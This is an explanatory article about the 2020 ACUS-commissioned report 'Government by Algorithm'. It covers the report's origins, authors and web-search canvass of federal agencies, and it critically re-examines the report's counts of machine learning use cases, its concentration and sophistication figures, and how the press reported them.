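# The 2020 report "Government by Algorithm": origins, authors, method and counts

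## Who commissioned the report and who wrote it

*Government by Algorithm: Artificial Intelligence in Federal Administrative Agencies* (2020) is a 122-page report by David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and colleagues on how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). A team from Stanford University and New York University (NYU) wrote it for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. The team searched public sources for signs of AI use at 142 agencies and interviewed officials for a set of case studies. It then examined the legal and practical problems these tools create for a government that has to explain its decisions.

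### ACUS and its mandate

Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy each called a temporary conference on federal administrative procedure, and Kennedy's conference recommended a permanent one. Congress created it in 1964 as the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). In 1995 Congress set aside $600,000 to close ACUS, but later revived it.

The law governing the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is in Title 5 of the U.S. Code. ACUS has between 75 and 101 members. Many are agency heads or their delegates, and up to 40 come from outside government, who are practising lawyers, scholars and others who know the field. Only the chair receives a salary. Under section 591, the purposes of ACUS include letting agencies study shared problems with the help of outside experts and improving "the use of science in the regulatory process". Section 594 allows it to study the "efficiency,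 adequacy, and fairness" of agency procedure, collect information from agencies, publish reports, and make recommendations to agencies, the President, Congress and the Judicial Conference, which represents the federal courts. Engstrom and colleagues cite both sections as the basis for commissioning the report.

ACUS can study agencies' use of software because Congress defined "administrative procedure" broadly. Under section 592, the term covers any aspect of an agency's organization or management that may affect the fairness or speed of what it does, such as a program that picks out taxpayers for audit. Military and foreign affairs functions fall outside ACUS's remit.

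These sections do not let ACUS give orders. Engstrom told the radio outlet Federal News Network that ACUS lacks "hard-edged authority" and works through its members. ACUS would give the report to the agency representatives among its members and try to get it to agency heads and general counsels.

### The gap the authors wanted to fill

In the same interview, Engstrom said the team took up the subject because debate about government AI had centred on criminal justice uses such as predictive policing and risk scores for bail, parole and sentencing. Civil regulation had drawn much less attention, though Engstrom saw "a quiet revolution" under way there.

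Engstrom and colleagues write that scholars had speculated at length about how government should regulate AI but knew very little about how agencies used it themselves, how they acquired it or who oversaw it. Meanwhile, a bill before Congress, the AI in Government Act, aimed to bring technical expertise into agencies, and several jurisdictions had moved to ban facial recognition. Engstrom and colleagues argue that sensible rules are hard to write without knowing what agencies do. They take no general position on whether any particular government use of AI is desirable.

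"Government by Algorithm" uses "AI" to mean machine learning, which trains a model on data to pick up patterns that no programmer wrote down. In supervised learning, the training data include known outcomes, called labels, and the model learns to predict them. A tax agency might train a model on past audits to estimate which new returns understate the tax owed. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabeled data. For example, software can use it to group thousands of public comments on a proposed rule by topic.

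The terms "enforcement" and "adjudication" come from administrative law, the law that governs how agencies work. Enforcement means finding and pursuing people or firms that break the rules an agency administers. Adjudication means deciding an individual case, such as a claim for disability benefits or a patent application.

*Government by Algorithm* traces agencies' automation of their work from the "expert systems" that Herbert Simon championed in the 1960s and 1970s, through the performance data of the 1990s, to the data mining of the 2000s. Expert systems ran on if-then rules that a person could read, but a modern model may use hundreds or thousands of variables, and even its engineers may not fully understand how it arrived at a result. Administrative law, however, generally requires an agency to give reasons when its actions affect someone's rights. Engstrom called this conflict a "collision"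 in a February 2019 interview for Stanford News' *Stanford policy lab explores government use of artificial intelligence*. A class of students was already working on it by then.

### From the commission to the release

ACUS announced the project in a press release on 28 November 2018. It would work with the Stanford and NYU law schools to produce a report on "existing and potential uses" of AI in adjudication, rulemaking and other regulatory work (ACUS 2018). The report would go to the Office of the Chairman, which would share the findings across the government and might use them to develop recommendations. Students would do much of the research in a policy practicum, a course in which faculty-led teams work for an outside client. Paul Verkuil, a former ACUS chairman, would advise on parts of the project. ACUS did not state a fee or deadline. It also announced that it would work separately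 with Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, on narrower questions about the same technology.

On its project page, ACUS states that its Office of the Chair commissioned the report "in 2020", which cannot be right because the announcement came more than a year earlier. ACUS also describes the second part of the report there as devoted to promising future uses of AI, but the second part of the finished report consists of case studies. The plan for the course did include a forward-looking part, so whoever wrote the page probably worked from that plan and took the year from the report's cover.

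The course description, Stanford Law School's *Administering by Algorithm*, records that plan. Students were to map what agencies were doing with AI, predict where it would spread in the near and medium term, and then help build a framework for the legal and philosophical questions. Each team received a group of agencies. The course was open to the whole university, and the instructors hoped to attract both technical students who could judge where the technology was heading and law students who knew the doctrine.

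By late February 2019 the class was well under way, with law students and computer scientists on each team. According to Stanford News, the teams first reviewed the agencies, which were then planned to be the 100 most important. Wherever they found an algorithm involved in a decision, they had to work out whether it was AI, machine learning or "something far more basic". They then approached the agencies. Cristina Ceballos, a law student who was also doing a doctorate in philosophy, said that she would not have known what to ask officials without the computer scientists on the team.

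The same month, the team held a roundtable at NYU Law School for agency technologists and officials. Engstrom later recalled that some of them worked just down the street from one another but did not necessarily know what the other agency was building. His recollection covers only one meeting, but it suggests that outsiders were unlikely to find a ready-made list of the government's tools.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gave the project money in March 2019, according to HAI's September 2020 policy brief, *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020). By then ACUS had announced the project and the class had been running for weeks. Both law schools and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research also supported the team.

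ACUS's role as client was public throughout. Thomson Reuters' *AI In The Regulatory State* identified ACUS as the client in June 2019. That autumn, Engstrom spoke at a Stanford AI conference about the obstacles agencies faced, as Vanian (2019) reported in *What Companies Can Learn From the U.S. Government's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The authors also took comments at an ACUS plenary session and at several academic meetings. On 3 February 2020, Engstrom and Ho presented the results at Stanford, as reported in The Stanford Daily's *Researchers discuss use of artificial intelligence in government agencies* (2020). The report was released on 18 February, and Stanford Law School (2020) announced it jointly with ACUS and NYU.

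### The lead authors and the students

All four lead authors were lawyers, and none of their biographies in the report lists a degree in computer science.

David Freeman Engstrom was a professor and associate dean at Stanford Law School, with a doctorate in political science. Daniel Ho, a professor of law and political science at Stanford, directed its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab and was an associate director of HAI. Catherine Sharkey held a chair at NYU School of Law, advised on two American Law Institute restatements of tort law, and was a public member of ACUS. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a justice of the Supreme Court of California and a visiting professor at Stanford. He sat on HAI's board and had earlier served on the ACUS Council as a presidential appointee.

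Two of the four authors had formal ties to ACUS, and two helped run an institute that paid for some of the work. These ties matter much less here than they would in an audit of ACUS, where they would be a serious problem. The team was studying other agencies, and ACUS often relies on scholars from its own membership (Coglianese was also a public member). The connections probably helped the team get officials to talk.

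When they announced the report, ACUS and the law schools called the four "principal advisors". The report's contributors' page shows that they did much more than advise, and that other people also wrote a good deal of it. The table lists each chapter's named authors, with students and research assistants in italics.

| Chapter | Authors |
|---|---|
| Executive summary and introduction | Cuéllar, Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey, *Liza Starr* |
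| Survey of agency use of AI | Engstrom, Ho, *Liza Starr* |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Engstrom |
| Customs and Border Protection | *Nitisha Baronia*, *Cristina Ceballos*, Cuéllar, Ho |
| Social Security Administration | Ho, *Derin McLeod* |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Ho, *Urvashi Khandelwal*, *Alex Yu* |
| Food and Drug Administration | Sharkey |
| Federal Communications Commission and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | *Nitisha Baronia*, Cuéllar, Engstrom, Ho |
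| Postal Service | *Shawn Musgrave* |
| Building internal capacity | *Nitisha Baronia*, Engstrom, Ho, *Shawn Musgrave*, Sharkey |
| Transparency and accountability | Engstrom |
| Bias and disparate impact | Ho |
| Hearing rights | Engstrom, *Amit Haim*, Ho |
| Gaming and adversarial learning | Engstrom, Ho, *Liza Starr* |
| Contractors and competitions | Engstrom, *Reed Sawyers* |

Engstrom, Ho or both helped write every chapter except those on the Food and Drug Administration and the Postal Service. Musgrave wrote the Postal Service chapter alone. Students or research assistants are named as authors of eleven of the fifteen chapters, and many more students are listed as contributors to chapters that others wrote. The report relied heavily on the computer scientists among them for its technical judgments. Khandelwal, for instance, was in the fourth year of a computer science doctorate while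 working on the patent chapter. Engstrom said the team included ten computer science PhDs.

Sources differ on how many students took part. Stanford News counted 25 in February 2019, and Thomson Reuters repeated that figure in June. The acknowledgments name 28 who enrolled in the practicum, but the wording doesn't rule out others. In the release announcement, Stanford Law School and its partners credited 30 Stanford students and five from NYU, 35 in all. This highest figure may include people who joined after the course, since the acknowledgments also list nine research assistants, eight of whom are not among the 28, which would bring the total to 36. None of the sources explains the difference, and it doesn't affect the findings.

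The report has three parts. The first is a survey of AI use across the federal government, drawn from public sources, and the second is a set of case studies based on interviews with officials. The third covers problems common to many agencies, including technical capacity, transparency, bias, the right to a hearing, gaming of the algorithms and reliance on contractors.

### What ACUS did with it

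According to a disclaimer at the front of the report, its opinions and recommendations are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of ACUS or its members. Under section 595 of the U.S. Code, ACUS adopts recommendations through its Assembly, the full membership meeting in plenary session. The team reported to the Office of the Chairman, so its conclusions did not have the Assembly's backing.

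ACUS stated its own position ten months later in Statement #20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 December 2020. It lists nine matters for agencies to consider when they adopt or change an AI system: transparency, harmful bias, technical capacity, how to obtain systems, data, privacy, security, who has the authority to decide, and oversight. ACUS drew on two commissioned reports, *Government by Algorithm* and Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, and on the advice of experts who met with the committee that drafted the Statement.

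The ACUS Statement reflects the work of both Engstrom and colleagues and Coglianese. Engstrom and colleagues had warned that openness about an enforcement algorithm can help the people it targets evade it, and ACUS recognizes the same risk for enforcement agencies. They had also proposed that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for humans to decide, as a check on the automated system. ACUS suggests more loosely that agencies may need to benchmark their systems against the status quo. Coglianese had argued that an algorithm should be compared with the process it would replace, because human decision-making is also opaque and prone to bias. ACUS likewise tells agencies to weigh the biases of an AI system against those of the existing system.

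Engstrom and his colleagues at Stanford and NYU insist that technical capacity "must come from within" agencies. ACUS was noticeably less committed to this view and treats building or buying as a trade-off. In-house tools may fit an agency's work better, while outside suppliers may offer more sophisticated ones sooner. The Statement is not binding, like everything else ACUS adopts.

ACUS returned to the subject in December 2024 with guidance on the safe and responsible use of algorithmic tools, one of three recommendations described in The Regulatory Review's *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State* (2025). Its chair was vacant in January 2025, according to an ACUS organization chart (2025), but it has kept working. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) covers four new ones, and the White House (2026) asked Congress for $3.43 million to fund ACUS in fiscal 2027.

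## How the researchers searched public records for AI use

For the first part of *Government by Algorithm*, researchers went through the agencies one at a time, searched public sources for signs of machine learning, and sorted what they found into categories. Engstrom and colleagues call this both a survey and a canvass. "Canvass" describes it better, since the work was not based on a questionnaire.

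### Choosing the agencies

The team took its list from the *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies*, which Jennifer Selin and David Lewis wrote for ACUS. It records how each federal body is organized, how many political appointees it has and the limits on removing them. ACUS published the second edition in December 2018, just before the Stanford course began. According to ACUS, that edition was the first to include bureaus within agencies. This mattered for the canvass because many bureaus, such as the Food and Drug Administration within the Department of Health and Human Services, do work of their own that the public would recognize.

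The Sourcebook lists roughly 300 bodies. Engstrom and colleagues removed 125 that had fewer than 400 employees, which kept the work manageable. They also removed 21 military and intelligence bodies, such as the Missile Defense Agency, because reliable public information about them is hard to get. That left 142, which implies a starting list of 288. They count each of the 142 as an "agency", whether it is a whole department, a bureau inside one or an independent body.

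Four bodies stayed on the list despite having too few employees, because the team found them interesting:

- the Civil Rights Division of the Department of Justice
- the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve
- the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people with low incomes
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

Engstrom and colleagues do not explain whether the figure of 125 already allows for these four. If it doesn't, the starting list had 284 bodies.

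The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is an odd choice because it oversees the intelligence agencies, which the team had left out for lack of public information. Engstrom and colleagues give no reason for keeping it beyond "substantive interest". One body in 142 can hardly change the results, but the list was partly a matter of judgment, so it is not quite accurate to describe the 142 as the largest agencies by number of employees.

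The size cutoff probably affects the results more than the exclusion of military and intelligence bodies. Small agencies have fewer people who could build or buy machine learning tools, so the share of agencies using AI would probably be lower if the team had included them. Including the military and intelligence bodies might well have raised it.

The number of agencies to search also changed during the project. In the course plan, the instructors at Stanford Law School wrote of canvassing "the hundreds of agencies" in the federal government. By June 2019 the students were looking closely at 100 of the most important ones and, as Thomson Reuters reported, phoning around for examples elsewhere. The Stanford Daily quoted Engstrom in February 2020 as saying that they had canvassed 120. He gave Federal News Network the same number after the report was published, although the report put it at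 142.

Engstrom's figure of 120 agencies was probably an old one, not the size of a smaller study. Both times he gave it, he said 45% of agencies were using or trying AI, the same share as in the printed report. That share is based on 64 agencies, which would be 53% of 120. Engstrom and colleagues do not explain when or why they lengthened the list.

### What counted as AI and as a use case

Engstrom and colleagues use "AI/ML" as shorthand for recent forms of machine learning. Their examples are neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected units, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They exclude systems that run on hand-written rules, such as web tools that determine eligibility for nutrition benefits. They also exclude conventional statistical inference, such as estimating whether one thing causes another, and automation without learning,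 such as an online case management system.

These exclusions are based on technique, regardless of how much a system matters to the people it affects. A chatbot that answers questions about rental assistance counts, but a rule-based program that decides whether a family gets food benefits would not. The canvass therefore shows where the federal government has adopted one family of methods, not how far it has automated its decisions.

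A "use case" is an instance in which an agency had considered using or had already deployed machine learning "to carry out a core function". This definition is broad, so the data could include tools still at the planning stage if an agency or one of its representatives had expressed interest in them.

Engstrom and colleagues left out research that an agency had no intention of using, such as a paper by a Federal Reserve economist who uses machine learning but whose work has little to do with the Fed's regulatory duties. They also left out the regulation of other people's AI, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for high-frequency trading algorithms and federal safety rules for self-driving cars. They did count the Postal Service's own project on self-driving mail vehicles. They also treated heavy use of AI in an industry as a hint that the industry's regulator might be using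 it too.

Engstrom and colleagues admit that the exclusion of "pure research" was hard to apply. One of their categories, "regulatory research, analysis, and monitoring", covers "tools (or research)" that inform an agency's policymaking. The exclusion is especially hard to apply to agencies such as NASA and the United States Geological Survey, where research is a large part of the core function. Both rank near the top of the counts and might have ranked lower under a stricter reading of "pure research".

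### The search, step by step

For each agency, the researchers followed the same four steps, which Engstrom and colleagues set out in an endnote:

1. They searched the web for the agency's full name together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and collected results from at least the first three pages. They did not rely on acronyms such as USPTO, which they considered too unspecific.
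2. They searched the agency's own website for the same two terms.
3. They used the minus operator, which tells a search engine to leave out pages containing a given word, to remove use cases they had already found.
4. They checked their list against Algorithm Tips, an online database of noteworthy algorithms in use in the federal government.

For instance, a researcher working on the Postal Service might first find its handwriting recognition tool. Excluding pages about handwriting would then make it easier to find the self-driving vehicles.

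The method is simple enough for someone else to repeat, but each step can miss relevant pages. A page about "facial recognition" or "predictive analytics" that contained neither search term would not match. The minus operator removes any page that mentions the known tool, even if the page also describes another one. Three pages of results may be enough for an obscure bureau but far too few for NASA. Three was only the minimum, but Engstrom and colleagues do not report how often researchers read more.

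To fill some of the gaps, the team drew on congressional testimony, press releases, news articles, academic studies, and reports by companies and nonprofits. Thomson Reuters also lists procurement records and the privacy notices that agencies publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The team also used data mining reports, which are particularly useful because the law requires some agencies to publish them, whether or not they want attention. In its 2018 report, for example, the Treasury described a system that the Internal Revenue Service uses to score the fraud risk of tax returns that claim a refund.

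It is unclear what happened to the examples that students collected by phone. Engstrom and colleagues do not mention phone calls when they describe the canvass, and they state that publicly available information defines the use cases. Perhaps the team could use calls to find leads but had to confirm them in public documents.

The searches ran for eight months, from January to August 2019, so the results, which Engstrom and colleagues call a snapshot, don't reflect a single date. An agency that announced a new tool that summer could appear in the data or not, depending on when someone searched for it.

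### The questionnaire that stayed a pilot

The original course plan listed surveys as a possible method, and during a pilot phase the team sent one to agency officials through ACUS. Engstrom and colleagues then settled on the web search as "the most reliable protocol" for finding use cases.

"Government by Algorithm" does not report what the survey asked, how many officials received it or how many replied, so outsiders can't check the researchers' judgment. It is still plausible, because officials in a large department may not know what a colleague in another office is building. Many would also have had to decide for themselves whether a piece of software was machine learning, whereas the researchers could apply one definition throughout.

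By giving up the questionnaire, the team lost the chance for officials to report that their agency had no AI. If a search finds nothing, the agency may have no AI, or it may have some and never have written about it.

The count of AI use cases came from public records, not from agencies' responses. Route Fifty's *Where to find AI in federal agencies* (2020) mistakenly credited the Office of Justice Programs with the most use cases "of the responding agencies". The mistake is understandable, since Engstrom and colleagues titled this part of the report "A Survey of Federal Agency Use of AI".

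### The appendix and its coding fields

Engstrom and colleagues recorded each use case as a separate entry in their data and summarized them all in an online appendix, which they hosted at Stanford. ACUS also has a copy, *Appendix to Government by Algorithm Report* (2020), dated 19 October, eight months after the report's release.

The researchers coded the use cases on seven main points.

| Field | Possible codes |
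|---|---|
| Policy area | One primary area per agency, such as health or financial regulation |
| Task | Enforcement; regulatory research, analysis and monitoring; adjudication; public services and engagement; internal management |
| Stage | Planning; piloting or partially deployed; fully deployed |
| Developer | Agency staff; commercial contractor; non-commercial collaboration; a mix; data unavailable |
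| Method | Supervised learning; unsupervised learning; other, such as robotics; data unavailable |
| Data | Structured (numbers and categories); text; image; audio |
| Sophistication | Lower; medium; higher; insufficient detail |

Coders assigned each use case a policy area based on the agency rather than the tool. If an energy regulator used machine learning to catch violations, the use case would count under energy, because "law enforcement" is reserved for agencies whose main mission is law enforcement. For the task, coders chose the category that best described the tool's primary purpose, but 24 use cases received more than one code. The method field also divides supervised learning into classification, which predicts a category; regression, which predicts a number; and structured prediction, which produces something more complex, such as a chatbot's reply. It divides unsupervised learning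 into clustering, which groups similar items, and dimensionality reduction, which reduces many variables to a few.

A coder might have to infer a lot about a tool such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's system for analyzing complaints, though some fields are easy. The policy area is financial regulation, because the team classified the whole bureau that way, and the complaints are text. Engstrom and colleagues list the bureau's complaint analysis under regulatory research, analysis and monitoring. They also mention a complaint tool that received a second code, for public services and engagement, which makes sense because the public uses complaints to reach the government.

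The method is harder to determine because a short public description of software that groups complaints may fit either classification, which uses categories chosen in advance, or clustering, in which the software finds its own groupings. For some tools the stage can be uncertain too. A tool known only from a plan meets the definition of a use case, since the plan shows that an agency has considered using machine learning, but it can't show whether the agency later finished, changed or dropped the tool.

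With regression, a more basic question is whether a model is machine learning at all. A regression fits a formula to past data, such as loan losses and unemployment rates. An analyst can then use the formula to predict losses at a new unemployment rate. The coding scheme allows regression to be classed as supervised learning. The team's example of a lower-sophistication technique is logistic regression, a closely related method that estimates the likelihood of an outcome such as a borrower's default.

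Regression predates machine learning, however, and Engstrom and colleagues exclude conventional statistical inference. Their example of what they exclude is causal work, which suggests that a regression used to make predictions belongs in the data. But they also write that they cover only the most recent forms of machine learning, and their introduction contrasts models that use hundreds or thousands of variables with the relatively few in traditional statistics. By that standard, a plain regression should be excluded.

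Counting predictive regressions as AI is defensible but hard to do consistently. Government forecasters have long used them to predict things like tax revenue and caseloads. The search would have found such models only where someone had described them as AI or machine learning, so whether a model was counted could depend on its label.

### What public records miss and exaggerate

Agencies do not disclose everything they build, and the instructors wrote in the course description that some uses were "already in place but remain outside public view". Enforcement agencies have a particular reason for secrecy, because people could use what they learn about a tool to evade it. The canvass may therefore undercount enforcement tools more than chatbots, which are useful only if the public knows about them. Engstrom and colleagues do not claim to have found everything, and they accept that information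 from inside the government might give a different picture.

Publicity distorts the results in the other direction. The SEC's chair publicly described one of its tools for detecting insider trading in 2016, and its acting chief economist gave a speech about machine learning in 2017. An agency that did just as much but gave no speeches would have been harder to find. The team also found many agencies that boasted of "predictive analytics" or automation but used tools that were not machine learning, and it left those tools out. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that agencies sometimes called ordinary statistics machine learning because it sounded better.

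As a safeguard, the researchers read technical documentation where they could get it. This is the right check, but it could not have worked in many cases, because for most use cases the team's computer scientists found too little public documentation to tell precisely what method the agency was using. They judged some of the agencies' descriptions to be closer to marketing language. The researchers could still include a use case based on such a description, rating its sophistication as "insufficient detail".

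Documents also go out of date. Engstrom and colleagues thought the available ones leaned toward older technology, which would make agencies look less advanced than they were. Old documents could also have led the researchers to count projects that agencies had since abandoned, a risk with any tool known only from a plan. Overall, outdated documents could have raised or lowered the number of use cases.

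Engstrom and colleagues put the data through several rounds of quality control, mainly to settle borderline cases. They found this difficult because the agencies' descriptions, and sometimes the technology itself, changed during the checks. They do not report how many people coded each use case, how often coders disagreed or how many candidates the team threw out.

Engstrom and colleagues give no measure of how well their coders agreed, in either their methodology or their endnotes. Researchers who sort documents into categories often have two people code the same material separately and then publish such a measure. It would have been most useful for the distinctions the team found hardest, between research and practical use and between one task and another. The team mentions a data collection protocol with instructions for coders, but the endnotes contain only the search steps and a phrase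 or two from the rest.

Anyone can recode the use cases in the appendix and compare the results. Finding out what the team rejected would require repeating the searches, and many of the pages found in 2019 will have changed or disappeared.

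## What the counts say and how far they can be trusted

Engstrom and colleagues found signs of machine learning at 64 of the 142 agencies they examined (45%) and recorded 157 use cases there, or about two and a half per adopting agency. Agencies later reported about 1,200 uses in the inventories covered by FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*, and they launched hundreds more projects in the year to February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

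| Result | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies planning, piloting or using machine learning | 64 | 142 agencies | 45% |
| Use cases in full deployment | 53 | 157 use cases | 33% |
| Use cases developed by agency staff | 84 | 157 use cases | 53% |
| Supervised learning | not printed | use cases with a single method | about 71% |
| Structured or text data | not printed | unclear | 78% |

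The team seems to have dropped the decimals instead of rounding, since 53 out of 157 is 33.8% and 84 is 53.5%.

The figures for method and data are less reliable than the others. For 61% of the use cases, the team could not tell precisely which methods an agency was using. Only about 60 had enough detail, yet the coders classed well over 100 as supervised learning, so they must have inferred the method for more than 40 of these from thin descriptions. This is reasonable for a broad category, because software that predicts fraud is probably supervised learning whatever technique it uses. In its chart of data types, the team counted a use case once for each type it used. Because 32 used more than one type, the chart's total is larger than the number of use cases, and the 78% could be a share of either.

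### How many agencies were really using AI

In their executive summary, Engstrom and colleagues write that 45% of agencies "have experimented with" AI. In the results chapter, they claim only that these agencies had shown an interest in AI by "planning, piloting, or implementing" it. An agency that had only planned a single tool counts as much toward the 45% as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had ten use cases.

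Planned tools were the largest group. Route Fifty reported roughly 60 of them, and about 45 tools in pilots or partial deployment. The report does not give the number of agencies with at least one fully deployed tool. The 53 fully deployed tools can belong to at most 53 of the 142 agencies, or 37%. The true share was almost certainly lower, because some agencies had several tools.

Some press accounts lost this distinction. Bloomberg Law kept the wording about planning, piloting or implementing, but VentureBeat wrote that more than 40% of agencies had experimented with AI tools. *Washington Wrestles with AI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reported that the agencies had "used some form of AI".

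Even deployed tools usually helped officials make decisions rather than making them alone. Engstrom told Federal News Network that the team found few, if any, fully automated decisions in the federal government.

### Policy areas and tasks

Law enforcement had the most use cases of any policy area, followed by health, financial regulation, social welfare, commerce, environment, science and energy, "other", communications, agriculture, labor and employment, transportation, housing, and education.

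Law enforcement has the most use cases of any policy area, but probably at least a third of them belong to the Office of Justice Programs, which mainly gives grants to state and local justice systems and does no policing of its own. The coders assigned policy areas by agency, and Engstrom and colleagues describe this office as focused on law enforcement. It had 12 use cases, and the chart's scale stops at 35, so the law enforcement total is probably no higher than that.

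Regulatory research, analysis and monitoring was the most common task, with about 80 use cases. According to Route Fifty's figures, enforcement had about 55, public services and engagement had about 35, and internal management and adjudication had fewer. The counts add up to more than the 157 use cases because some had more than one task code.

Adjudication came last in the count, but Engstrom told Federal News Network that the team considered adjudication and enforcement the most important uses. A tool that checks draft decisions on disability benefits can affect many people, but it counts as one use case, the same as a chatbot still being planned.

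### Do 7% of agencies have 70% of the use cases?

Engstrom and colleagues write that about 7% of the agencies were responsible for 70% of the use cases. Seven percent of the 142 agencies is about ten, and 70% of the 157 use cases is about 110. But the ten agencies in their table have only 77 use cases, or 49%.

The left half of the table below gives the list from "Government by Algorithm", which excludes whole departments. The right half is a reconstruction that adds sub-agencies to their parent departments.

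| Agency, as printed | Use cases | Department or independent agency, reconstructed | Use cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Justice Programs | 12 | Health and Human Services | 19 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | Justice | 16 |
| NASA | 9 | Homeland Security | 16 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 8 | Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 |
| United States Geological Survey | 8 | Commerce | at least 10 |
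| Postal Service | 8 | NASA | 9 |
| Social Security Administration | 7 | Interior | at least 8 |
| Patent and Trademark Office | 6 | Postal Service | 8 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 5 | Social Security Administration | 7 |
| Customs and Border Protection | 4 | Labor | at least 5 |
| **Total** | **77 (49%)** | **Total** | **at least 108 (69%)** |

Three agencies missing from the printed list had four use cases each, the same number as the agency in tenth place. They are the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Adding them gives 13 agencies with 89 use cases, or 57% of the total. No other sub-agency or independent body had more than three, so reaching 70% would take at least 20 of the 142, or 14%.

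Counting by department gives a result much closer to the printed claim. A note to the original table gives the totals for Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. The Patent Office and NOAA both belong to Commerce, the Geological Survey to Interior, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to Labor. With the independent agencies included, ten bodies have at least 108 use cases. Two more use cases at any other bureau of Commerce, Interior or Labor would bring the total to 110.

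Engstrom and colleagues do not explain their calculation, so this may not be how they did it. If it is, the 7% mixes two ways of counting, because they treated each department as one agency when adding up the use cases but divided by a list of 142 that counts departments and their bureaus separately. Ten bodies would be a larger share of a list of only departments and independent agencies. AI use was concentrated either way, but the top ten individual agencies had about half of it.

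Use cases were also concentrated within departments. The Office of Justice Programs and the FBI account for all 16 of the Justice Department's use cases. The team found none in the department's other bureaus, including the Civil Rights Division, which it had specially kept on its list.

### The sophistication rating

The team's computer scientists graded the technique behind each use case and gave an example for each level:

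- **Lower:** logistic regression on structured data.
- **Medium:** a random forest whose builders had paid attention to its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of trees.
- **Higher:** deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, for "concept questioning" of the patent examination manual.

Engstrom gave further examples of each level of sophistication in The Wall Street Journal's *Most Government AI Tools Deemed Less-Sophisticated* (2020). The high example was a neural network that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses to sort workers' written accounts of their injuries. The medium example was a Postal Service tool that predicts delivery times. The low example was a Department of Veterans Affairs system that looks for veterans at elevated risk of suicide, based on factors such as hospital admissions and prescriptions.

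The rating has little to do with a tool's importance, as the veterans' tool illustrates. It does not measure accuracy either, although Engstrom and colleagues warn that less sophisticated tools will make it harder for agencies to become more accurate and efficient. An agency may also have good reason to choose a simple model. The report's chapter on transparency describes a trade-off between a tool's analytic power and how easily people can interpret it, which matters because a government has to give reasons for its decisions.

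The computer scientists had too little public detail to grade 61% of use cases. They graded 12% of all use cases as higher, which was 31% of those they could grade. These percentages are consistent with the Wall Street Journal's report that the team could analyze 61 of the 157 systems. The other 96 are 61% of the total. If 19 systems received the higher grade, that is 12% of 157 and 31% of 61, and the remaining 42 must have been graded lower or medium.

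The 12% is therefore a minimum. If the ungraded systems were like the graded ones, about 49 of the 157 would have been highly sophisticated. Engstrom and colleagues accept that they may have missed some highly sophisticated systems, but think "likely relatively few". They may be right, since some of the ungraded tools were still under development. But some agencies mentioned neural networks or facial recognition without giving enough detail for a grade, so the number missed is uncertain.

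The team asks readers to take the ratings "with a grain of salt", partly because reasonable people can disagree when they compare tools from very different fields.

The Wall Street Journal's headline that most government AI tools were "deemed less-sophisticated" was wrong. The computer scientists reached no verdict on most of the 157 tools, and gave only 42 of them (27%) a lower or medium grade.

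### The figures of 12% and 15%

In an article that described the report as published that day, VentureBeat wrote that only 15% of agencies used highly sophisticated AI. The posted report gives 12% in both the summary and the results. Route Fifty also printed 12% in March 2020, and Engstrom and colleagues repeated that figure in their policy brief that September.

VentureBeat quoted word for word the two sentences that follow the 12% figure in the executive summary, so its reporter clearly had some version of that passage. An advance copy may have had a different number, or the reporter may have made a mistake. Engstrom and colleagues mention no revision in the report or on the Stanford web page where they posted it. The difference is about five use cases. More seriously, the article misreported a share of use cases as a share of agencies.

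### Does government lag behind the private sector?

Engstrom and colleagues conclude from the ratings that deep learning had transformed the private sector but "only scratched the surface" of government. They were less cautious after the report's release. Engstrom told The Wall Street Journal that the data, "while limited", showed that the public sector lagged in using highly sophisticated AI. He and his colleagues wrote in the policy brief that few agencies rivaled the private sector's "sophistication and prowess".

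The ratings cannot show whether federal agencies lagged behind private companies, because the team did not rate any companies. A fair comparison would need a sample of companies, such as banks, insurers and delivery firms, graded on the same scale and from the same kind of public documents. Many of their tools would probably also be simple models or impossible to grade. Leading technology companies were surely ahead of the typical federal agency in 2019, but they were also ahead of the typical company.

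Other parts of the report give better evidence that government lags behind. By one estimate, the Social Security Administration kept its data in roughly 200 separate databases, and most of its supporting applications were in COBOL, an outdated programming language. Limits on federal salaries also made it hard for agencies to compete for engineers. These are good reasons to expect a lag, but they don't show how large it is.

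### What the in-house share shows

Agency staff developed 84 of the use cases, or 53%. This finding was useful because much of the earlier literature had focused on algorithms that governments bought from private companies. Engstrom and colleagues took it as a sign of "substantial creative appetite" within agencies.

Contractors developed about a third of the use cases, according to Route Fifty, and about 13% came from collaborations with non-commercial partners such as academic labs. VentureBeat incorrectly attributed all the use cases not developed in-house to contractors.

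The 53% attributed to in-house developers probably includes some tools that did not exist yet. Roughly 60 use cases were still plans, and the shares for the three types of developer add up to nearly 100%, so the coders must have named a developer for many of these plans. The search may also have favored in-house work, because agencies can describe their own projects freely, while contractors may treat the details as trade secrets.

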